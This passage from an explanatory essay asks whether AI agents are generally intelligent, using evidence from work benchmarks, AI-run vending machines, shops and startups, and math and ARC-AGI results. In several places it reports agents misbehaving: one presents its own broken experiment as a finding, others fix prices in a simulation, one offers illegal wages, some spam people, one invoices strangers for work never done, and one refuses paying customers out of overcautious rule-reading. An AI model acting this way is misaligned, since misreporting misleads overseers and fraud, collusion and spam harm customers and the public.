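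GDPval also has critics who think it covers the wrong occupations. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, has a rival benchmark called GDPx, which covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because the best models will matter most in a few fields. GDPx's approach makes sense for an investor who wants to know where AI will make money, but a test that includes ordinary occupations is more useful for judging whether AI is general.

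GDPval's more optimistic results are still relevant to paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues also saw potential for a professional overseeing the model to finish tasks faster and more cheaply than an expert alone. A lawyer who gets a usable first draft half the time may save many hours, but she is the one selling the work, with the agent as one of her tools.

### Epoch AI's own work

A freelance project with a complete brief leaves out much of an ordinary job. Employees usually also have to work out what the task should be, find the right information and notice when a result makes no sense.

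In October, Epoch AI tested six models on work of this kind by giving them 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch AI then graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to its staff.

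*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for those two newer models and four others on work from Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. A manager who picked a model by that index would still need someone to check its work.

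A model can score 65% without being able to do 65% of the job, because the standards it meets may be the easy ones and failing the others can ruin the result. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if the rest of such a report were competent, a reader who trusted it would learn something false. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to understand easily, whereas a staff designer made a clean one.

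The finding that no model met the standard is less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the organisation keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the models will always do badly on what is left. The test also covers only a few tasks at one research organisation, and agents might do better at other work, such as processing insurance claims. But it is good evidence that the best current models can't simply take over a researcher's job, because the graders knew exactly what they would have needed from a colleague.

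### What the agent's owner would earn

An agent that fails most projects could still make money if the accepted ones pay enough to cover the rest. Suppose an owner takes on N projects. Let a be the share that clients accept, F the fee for each accepted project, C the computing cost of each attempt, and H the cost of the time a person spends checking it. If clients pay nothing for rejected work, then:

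net earnings = N × (a × F − C − H)

Say the owner takes 100 projects at $200 each, the median fee in the Remote Labor Index. Computing costs $50 per project. Checking each project takes an hour, which the owner values at $22, roughly what the freelancers in the index earned per hour ($632.60 ÷ 28.9 hours). Each attempt then costs $72, or $7,200 in total. At Fable 5.2's automation rate, clients accept 41 projects and pay $8,200, so the owner makes $1,000. At Fable 5's rate from July, clients accept 16 and the owner loses $4,000. The owner breaks even at an acceptance rate of 36% ($72 ÷ $200).

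The result depends heavily on both the fee and the computing cost. The table repeats the calculation with a fee of $630, close to the index average, and with computing costs of $150, the most that Fable 5 could spend on a project in the July tests.

| Projects accepted out of 100 | Computing cost per project | Net earnings at $200 each | Net earnings at $630 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $50 | −$4,000 | $2,880 |
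| 16 | $150 | −$14,000 | −$7,120 |
| 41 | $50 | $1,000 | $18,630 |
| 41 | $150 | −$9,000 | $8,630 |

Computing may cost more than $50 with the best model. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, $50 buys 1.25 million tokens of input and a million of output. A long project can use up the input quickly because every tool call resends the whole prompt. Kan and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A cheaper model would cost less per attempt but would probably complete fewer projects to the client's standard.

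The owner might try to save the $22 by having another AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built such a checker, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. Even if the checker had accepted every good project, an owner who relied on it would have sent clients almost two bad projects for each good one. On a site where clients leave ratings, the owner would soon have trouble finding more work. A careful owner needs to know enough about architecture or animation to reject bad work, and someone with those skills could earn money as an architect or animator.

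An agent's owner could do better by taking only the jobs that agents are good at. The 41% is an average over very different kinds of work, and an owner who accepted only written reports, logos and simple audio jobs might have a much higher pass rate. This is the strongest reason to believe that some people, in China or elsewhere, are making money as Huang described. They could do so with an agent that isn't general, as long as they knew which jobs to give it.

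But other people, including the clients, can also use agents for those jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became less predictive of who would be hired, the hourly rate became more predictive, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. An owner can't count on charging $200 for a report once clients know that an agent can write it for much less.

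Some of the money seems to be going to people who work with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Neither study tracked agents selling their services, so they can't show how many agents have found clients.

The calculation above also assumes that 100 clients have already hired the agent. In Epoch AI's test, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent is given the work, and the index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client. In practice, an agent would have to find suitable jobs, write convincing proposals, agree on a price and answer questions, probably with no history of good reviews. If it sent ten proposals for every job it won, at $1 each in computing and site fees, finding 100 jobs would cost $1,000, which would wipe out the profit from the 41 accepted projects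 at $200 each.

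## Can an agent start and run a profitable business?

Running a business involves more than freelance work, where an agent can wait for a client to describe the job. A business owner has to find something people want to buy, make it, reach customers, charge more than it costs, obey the law and correct mistakes for as long as the business lasts. Agents are already good at some of these tasks and bad at others.

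On 30 November 2026, for example, an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 opened an online business called Same Day Funeral Programs. The idea was sensible, since a grieving family may need programmes at very short notice. The agent built a website and made two sales. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these brought in $338. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss of $503, so the agent must have spent about $840. Andon Labs is a San Francisco company that tests agents by having them run businesses, first in simulations and later with real money.

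### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent gets $500 and one year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

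Andon Labs made this version harder than the original after seeing what happened to its real vending machines. Some suppliers try to overcharge or trick the agent, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent also has to keep track of what it did months earlier.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Early models did far worse. In the original version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after wrongly concluding that someone had hacked its bank account, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of a post by Andon Labs. Failures now tend to be less dramatic. Andon Labs finds that the leading models keep using their tools at a steady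 rate all year and get good prices by haggling or changing supplier, which suggests that weaker ones lose money by slowing down or overpaying.

Even Astra made only about a quarter of what a good human player could make. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. That figure is a calculation, and a person who had never run a vending machine might do much worse. On the original version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline in May 2025, according to technews.

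The simulation is a good test of buying, pricing and staying organised. It hardly tests whether an agent can find customers, because the program supplies them.

The simulation also has no law enforcement. When several agents ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Distill Intelligence, a news digest, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. In the United States, people who fix prices with competitors can go to prison, so a real company couldn't rely on profits from price-fixing.

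It is unclear how much the agents gained from these deals. Vending Times gives Opus 5's average balance in the competition as $11,182, but that is also its score from running a machine alone, so the article may have mixed up the two tests. Astra had no competitors, so its $15,515 can't have come from a cartel. However, the score measures only money in the bank, so refusing a refund the agent owed would raise it.

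### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers in a chat program. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without the agent knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

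The agent was good at finding unusual products, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

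For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, such as an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss then became rare. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. According to technews, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. So agents can run a profitable business if it is small enough and people help.

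The agents needed a lot of help. People stocked the shelves, and the agent couldn't buy anything without going through a human. Staff also had to stop it from breaking the law. It was ready to fix a price in advance for a large order of January onions, which a 1958 US law bans. It also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters trying out a similar machine talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. A human shopkeeper would probably have refused, though few shopkeepers face so many people trying to trick them.

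In April 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of two larger businesses. Luna, which runs on Claude models, got $100,000 to open a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, got $21,000 for a café in Stockholm. Both handled much of the setup well. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Mona arranged electricity, internet, outdoor seating permits and accounts with wholesalers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. But Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu.

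Neither business had made a profit by the autumn. Luna had $60,000 left in September, and Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers in the shop on a sunny afternoon. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of the agent's tokens. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

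According to technews, high rent and wages make it hard for the two businesses to break even. Many human owners also lose money in their first year. But on its worst days the café would have lost money even with free rent and staff, so its main problem is a lack of customers. Publicity should have made it easier for both businesses to attract customers than for an ordinary new shop. According to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each task in running a shop but that "something more strategic" might be missing.

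The staff at Andon Market also do more than carry out orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking the shelves. According to Slashdot, one clerk said "It's almost like I'm running the store", although he also called Luna a decent manager.

In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it did not act entirely independently. It had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs.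 If so, the shop may be worth its losses to Andon Labs, but because of the publicity rather than Luna's skill as a shopkeeper.

### Starting with an idea and some money

Customers are even harder to find for a business that nobody has heard of. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol had $350 and 24 hours to grow a business with a working phone app and 61 users. The agent made several useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. Most of that was presumably spent on computing, because the agent's own balance fell by only $99.50.

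In a follow-up, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Muse was inactive for over 40 hours straight. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Its blunt instruction may have encouraged this behaviour, but a human employee would be expected to know that billing strangers for imaginary work is fraud.

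The trial that produced the funeral business had stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, according to Faisal. The agents could advertise but not send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

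| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Yet an agent that spent nothing would have finished at $0, ahead of all 15 businesses, so profit over three days is a poor measure of which agent is best at business.

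Fable's sales are more informative. Strangers found its businesses and bought funeral programmes and reports on building energy codes. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If 4% had bought something, with the same spending and average price, revenue would have been $698 × 4 ÷ 1.7, or about $1,642, and the businesses would have lost about $69.

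This calculation supports Andon Labs' conclusion that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. However, the losses exclude computing costs, which in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial were nearly eight times everything else the agents paid for. The agents also had some human help, which Astra requested 21 times. On the other hand, most human founders would also be losing money after three days, and there is no human baseline because Andon Labs ranked only AI models.

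### How errors add up

An agent running a business for months takes thousands of steps, so even rare errors can add up. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the business. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its chance of getting through 3,000 steps, about the number of messages in a short Vending-Bench run, is less than one in ten trillion.

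Yet agents often finish these runs with a profit, so the calculation must be too pessimistic. Its mistake is to treat every error as fatal. A café that orders too much bread on Monday can order less on Tuesday. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps, and repairs a share r of those errors before they do lasting damage, its chance of getting through becomes (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ. For an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps:

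| Share of errors repaired | Chance of getting through 100 steps | Chance of getting through 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |

An agent that learns to notice and repair its mistakes can therefore last far longer, even if it makes just as many. The agents in the real shops often failed to do this. Mona lost track of its earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. Repeated mistakes like these also violate the assumption that errors are independent.

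A second agent can help only if it notices errors that the first one misses. In Project Vend, Anthropic added a chief executive agent to supervise the shopkeeper, but both ran on the same model. The supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some errors can't be undone, such as sending a spam email that thousands of people have already read.

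Avoiding errors isn't enough to make a business profitable, either. An agent could do its accounts perfectly, answer every email and still have no customers.

### Billion-dollar companies with one employee

A person might build a company worth more than $1 billion, the threshold in Fridman's definition of AGI, by using agents instead of employees. This would be less impressive than an agent doing it alone, but far beyond anything in these trials. Gil Luria was referring to both cases when he told Roytburg "it's a hypothetical".

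A founder who claims to have built one should be able to document its revenue, its value and who does the work. Headlines can confuse revenue with value. A founder who takes in $85 million in one very good month can multiply it by 12 and announce annual revenue of more than $1 billion, even if sales collapse the next month. And as the 50-cent app showed, a company with $1 billion in revenue may be worth much less. The price an outside buyer has paid is better evidence of value, but it can mislead too. If an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a company, the company is worth $1 billion on paper, but nobody has offered to buy the other 99% at that price.

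Staffing is the easiest part to misrepresent. Suppose one person sells prescription medicines through a website that agents built, while other companies provide the doctors, pharmacists and phone staff. The company has one employee, but hundreds of people do its work. Agents might have made this clever arrangement possible, but they wouldn't have replaced those people.

Small companies could become very valuable before AI agents existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. A one-person company worth that much would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds, and the founder might still make all the important decisions. To show what the agents contributed, the founder would have to say who chose the product, found the customers and dealt with the first crisis.

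### What would one success prove?

If an agent does build a billion-dollar company alone, it may simply have been the lucky one among many, as with the viral apps in Huang's example. If a million agents each have an independent one-in-a-million chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds and a 26% chance that two or more do. But if only 100 agents had tried with the same odds, the chance of any success would be just 0.01%, so a success would be strong evidence that the agents' real chances were much better than one in a million.

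Someone could still make money by launching a million businesses that were each almost certain to fail. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost an average of $183 each, before computing costs. At that rate a million would lose $183 million, which one company worth $1 billion would more than cover. If each business had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming that company, there would be a 37% chance that none did. The businesses could also burden other people with spam. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial sent 2,797 spam emails in three days, and at that rate a million agents would send about 400 million in the same period.

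One can reply that people also judge human founders by rare successes. Most new companies fail and very few are ever worth $1 billion, but people don't conclude that the successful founders had no ability. Requiring agents to succeed reliably would hold them to a standard that almost no human founder meets.

This is a good objection to dismissing agents because most of their businesses fail, but one success still wouldn't show that agents are as likely to succeed as human founders. If one in 10,000 human founders built a billion-dollar company and one in a million agents did, both groups could have famous successes, although the humans would be 100 times as likely to succeed. A fair comparison would count failures as well as successes and give both groups similar amounts of money and time.

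A founder's success is evidence that she is good at business, but we don't need it as evidence of general intelligence, because she can also learn a language, comfort a friend and find her way around a strange city. In Huang's argument, the company was the main evidence that the agent was generally intelligent, so it matters much more whether luck explains the company's success.

Luck is easier to rule out for an agent than for a human founder, because people can copy agents. The owner of a successful agent could have 1,000 copies each start a new business. If the first success was a one-in-a-million accident, all of the copies would almost certainly fail, so several more successes would be very hard to explain as luck.

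## Do tests of knowledge, reasoning and learning show general intelligence?

Tests of knowledge, reasoning and learning give more direct evidence of whether an AI is generally intelligent than business results do, because a business can lose money when nobody wants its product, however well its owner thinks. The tests also support Huang's conclusion more strongly than his own argument does.

### The case without money

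In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. The four academics, who work on philosophy, linguistics and AI, started from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and rejected requirements that they think people wrongly add to it.

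Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists four things that general intelligence does not require. The first is perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. The second is the ability to do everything, which no person has. The third is working like a human brain, since that is only one way to build a mind. The fourth is surpassing people, which would be superintelligence.

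Chen and colleagues accept that any threshold is arbitrary and that no single test is decisive. They would judge an AI by what it does, as people judge each other, and they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle tier is expert performance, which includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached the first two tiers.

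They also replied to common objections. The philosophy news site Daily Nous hosted a debate about the comment, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in which the article and its readers quote several of these replies:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models have no picture of how the world works | Having one only takes the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
| Models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it only spoke to them by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence |
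| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that spoke only when asked, but always accurately, would still be intelligent |
| Models confidently state falsehoods | People confidently assert false memories |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who trained for ten years is as good as one who reached the same level in a year |

The position dates back to 2023, when there was much less evidence for it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, the slow, unreliable 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier AI programs did only the jobs engineers had trained them for, whereas the new models could attempt almost any task someone could put into words. They conceded that these models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes,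 but for them generality mostly meant range, so a system could be general and still do many things badly. Chen and colleagues also require strong performance within each field, which makes their claim bolder and easier to test.

### Mathematics and physics

Mathematical results from 2026 have made it very hard to defend the prediction that language models will fail on truly new problems. This prediction follows from the view of some critics that the models are "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training data.

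FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

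In physics, agents show similar skill across a wider range of subjects. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. One problem, about a model of a black hole, requires finding a paper on a five-dimensional version, adapting its equations to four dimensions and writing a program to solve them. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Several of its correct answers had looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

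Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. If generality means range, Astra is more general in this field than any human expert. But part of the result comes from memory. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, many of which require detailed formulas from the literature, so it must have learned a great deal of published physics in training.

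The problems also call for applying known methods to new cases, which Chandra and colleagues compare to turning a crank, and only the final answer counts. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the theoretical conditions behind published results and tested whether models could work out the consequences. Five models solved between 18.6% and 74.4% of these problems without looking anything up, and the models still made conceptual errors when they had tools. The two benchmarks differ in their problems and marking, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but the gap suggests that physics is less thoroughly solved than a score of 49 out of 50 implies.

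A physicist also has to find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. If the question proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience, current agents are bad at making this switch and tend to propose problems about details that physicists find dull. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

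The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x is never off by much more than √x. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem it proves was the statement experts had already vetted, and several independently written programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without error.

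Few people expected this. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Confident statements about what AI can't do in mathematics have often been wrong, which is a reason to be wary of similar statements about other fields.

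The proof belongs in the top tier of Chen and colleagues' scheme, but a human contributed to it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is also too early to say how original the ideas are. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao notes that the proof exists only in Lean and expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it. Humans contributed less in other cases. Chandra and colleagues mention open problems that agents solved after prompts from people with no formal mathematical expertise.

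The results show that AI can reason about new and extremely difficult problems. How much they count towards general intelligence depends partly on whether AI reasons equally well where nothing checks its answers. Williams suggests that models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This could happen because a proof checker can check a model's answers thousands of times a day, while a model can't practise on thousands of real weddings. The Epoch AI work described earlier is less encouraging about how well models reason without such checks.

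### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning rather than knowledge. They come from François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small interactive games with no instructions or stated goal.

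A game like those in ARC-AGI-3 might show a blue square, a grey wall and some coloured tiles. One button moves the square left. Another seems to do nothing until the player presses it next to a tile and a gap opens in the wall. Moving through the gap ends the level, so that was probably the goal. The next level adds a tile that closes the gap again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies the demands of such games as novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which agents also face in real work.

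The score depends on how many actions the agent uses on each level compared with a human baseline, so an agent that wins by trying every action gets little credit. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of ten people could finish. The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this was too strict because one unlucky guess could ruin a good player's score. The organisation later made the baseline less sensitive to exceptional results, but a score of 100% still represents a good player rather than a typical one.

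Until the summer, this was the best evidence against AGI. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and the leading models have since reached the top of the scale. These are some of the results that ARC Prize lists for October and November:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
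|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The lower rows show that a model can solve most of the puzzles and almost none of the games, so the games measure something the puzzles don't. Given the results in the upper rows, people can no longer cite ARC-AGI-3 as proof that AI can't learn an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

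The harness made a large difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. GPT-6.2's perfect score also came with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. This matters for comparing models, but much less for Huang's claim, which was about agents. An agent includes its harness, and a harness that helps with any new game is a legitimate part of it. That would not hold if the harness contained hints about these particular games.

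Astra's run with the standard harness also cost far more than human play, at about $26,000 compared with one estimate of about $250 for people playing the games. Astra was efficient in its number of actions, but it used a great deal of computing to choose them.

ARC Prize's own competition raises a more serious doubt. On 4 December it announced that four teams had passed 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The top score was 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the competition entries as purpose-built methods that use very little computing power. Nobody thinks these programs are AGI, so a system can pass a test of general learning without being general. However, the general-purpose models at the top of the table already had many other abilities.

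### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A person who knows a lot but never admits to not knowing something is hard to work with. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because it doesn't refer to the share of all answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

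hallucination rate = questions answered wrongly ÷ questions not answered correctly

The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon.

A model with a high rate can still make fewer errors than one with a low rate. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 900 correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 50 false answers, while one that answers 400 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives 66. Someone who believes every answer the first model gives will be right about 95% of the time (900 ÷ 950), compared with 86% for the second (400 ÷ 466). The rate measures how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, or at least how often it declines to answer when it reaches them.

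Chen and colleagues reply that people also make confident mistakes. One reader of Daily Nous objected that a philosophy professor could say roughly which questions she was likely to get wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. The range from 4% to 59% shows that frequent guessing is not built into language models, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. But the problem may not disappear as models get better, since Carbon is more capable than Argon and guesses more. The test has no human baseline, and students routinely guess in exams that don't penalise wrong answers. Still, an agent working alone has to know when to stop and ask, so this weakness affects nearly every job it might do.

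### Notes are not the same as learning

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over the course of a game, but most human learning lasts much longer. A new employee is slow in the first week and reliable after a year, and keeps most of that improvement when moving to another company. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, remains the clearest gap between agents and people.

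On the August call, Huang said that an agent improves itself in a coarse-grained way when it rewrites its own instruction file. Rewriting changes only that file, while the billions of numbers set inside the model during training normally stay fixed.

The method can work well. An agent that wrongly sends an invoice in dollars can write "this client pays in euros" and get the next one right. It can also record which supplier delivers late or which command crashes a program. Because notes are easy to copy, one agent can share a discovery with 1,000 others within seconds, faster than any human workforce could.

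But the same fixed model selects what to write down. If it gets the cause of a failure wrong, it will save the wrong lesson and follow it next time. Space in the context window is also limited, and the agent has to find the right note when it needs it, which Luna failed to do with its own policy on lateness. Some skills can't be learned from written instructions. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle or recognise a faked signature that way, and a rule such as "make the charts less cluttered" won't give an agent a designer's judgment.

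After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. He also got better at drawing while looking in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Agents have roughly the opposite problem, because they can keep an exact record of what happened without becoming more skilled. Few people would say that Molaison lacked general intelligence, which supports the view that a model can have it without continual learning. But he couldn't have held most jobs. The lack of continual learning therefore matters a great deal if AGI means doing the work that people do, but much less if it means reasoning well about whatever comes up.

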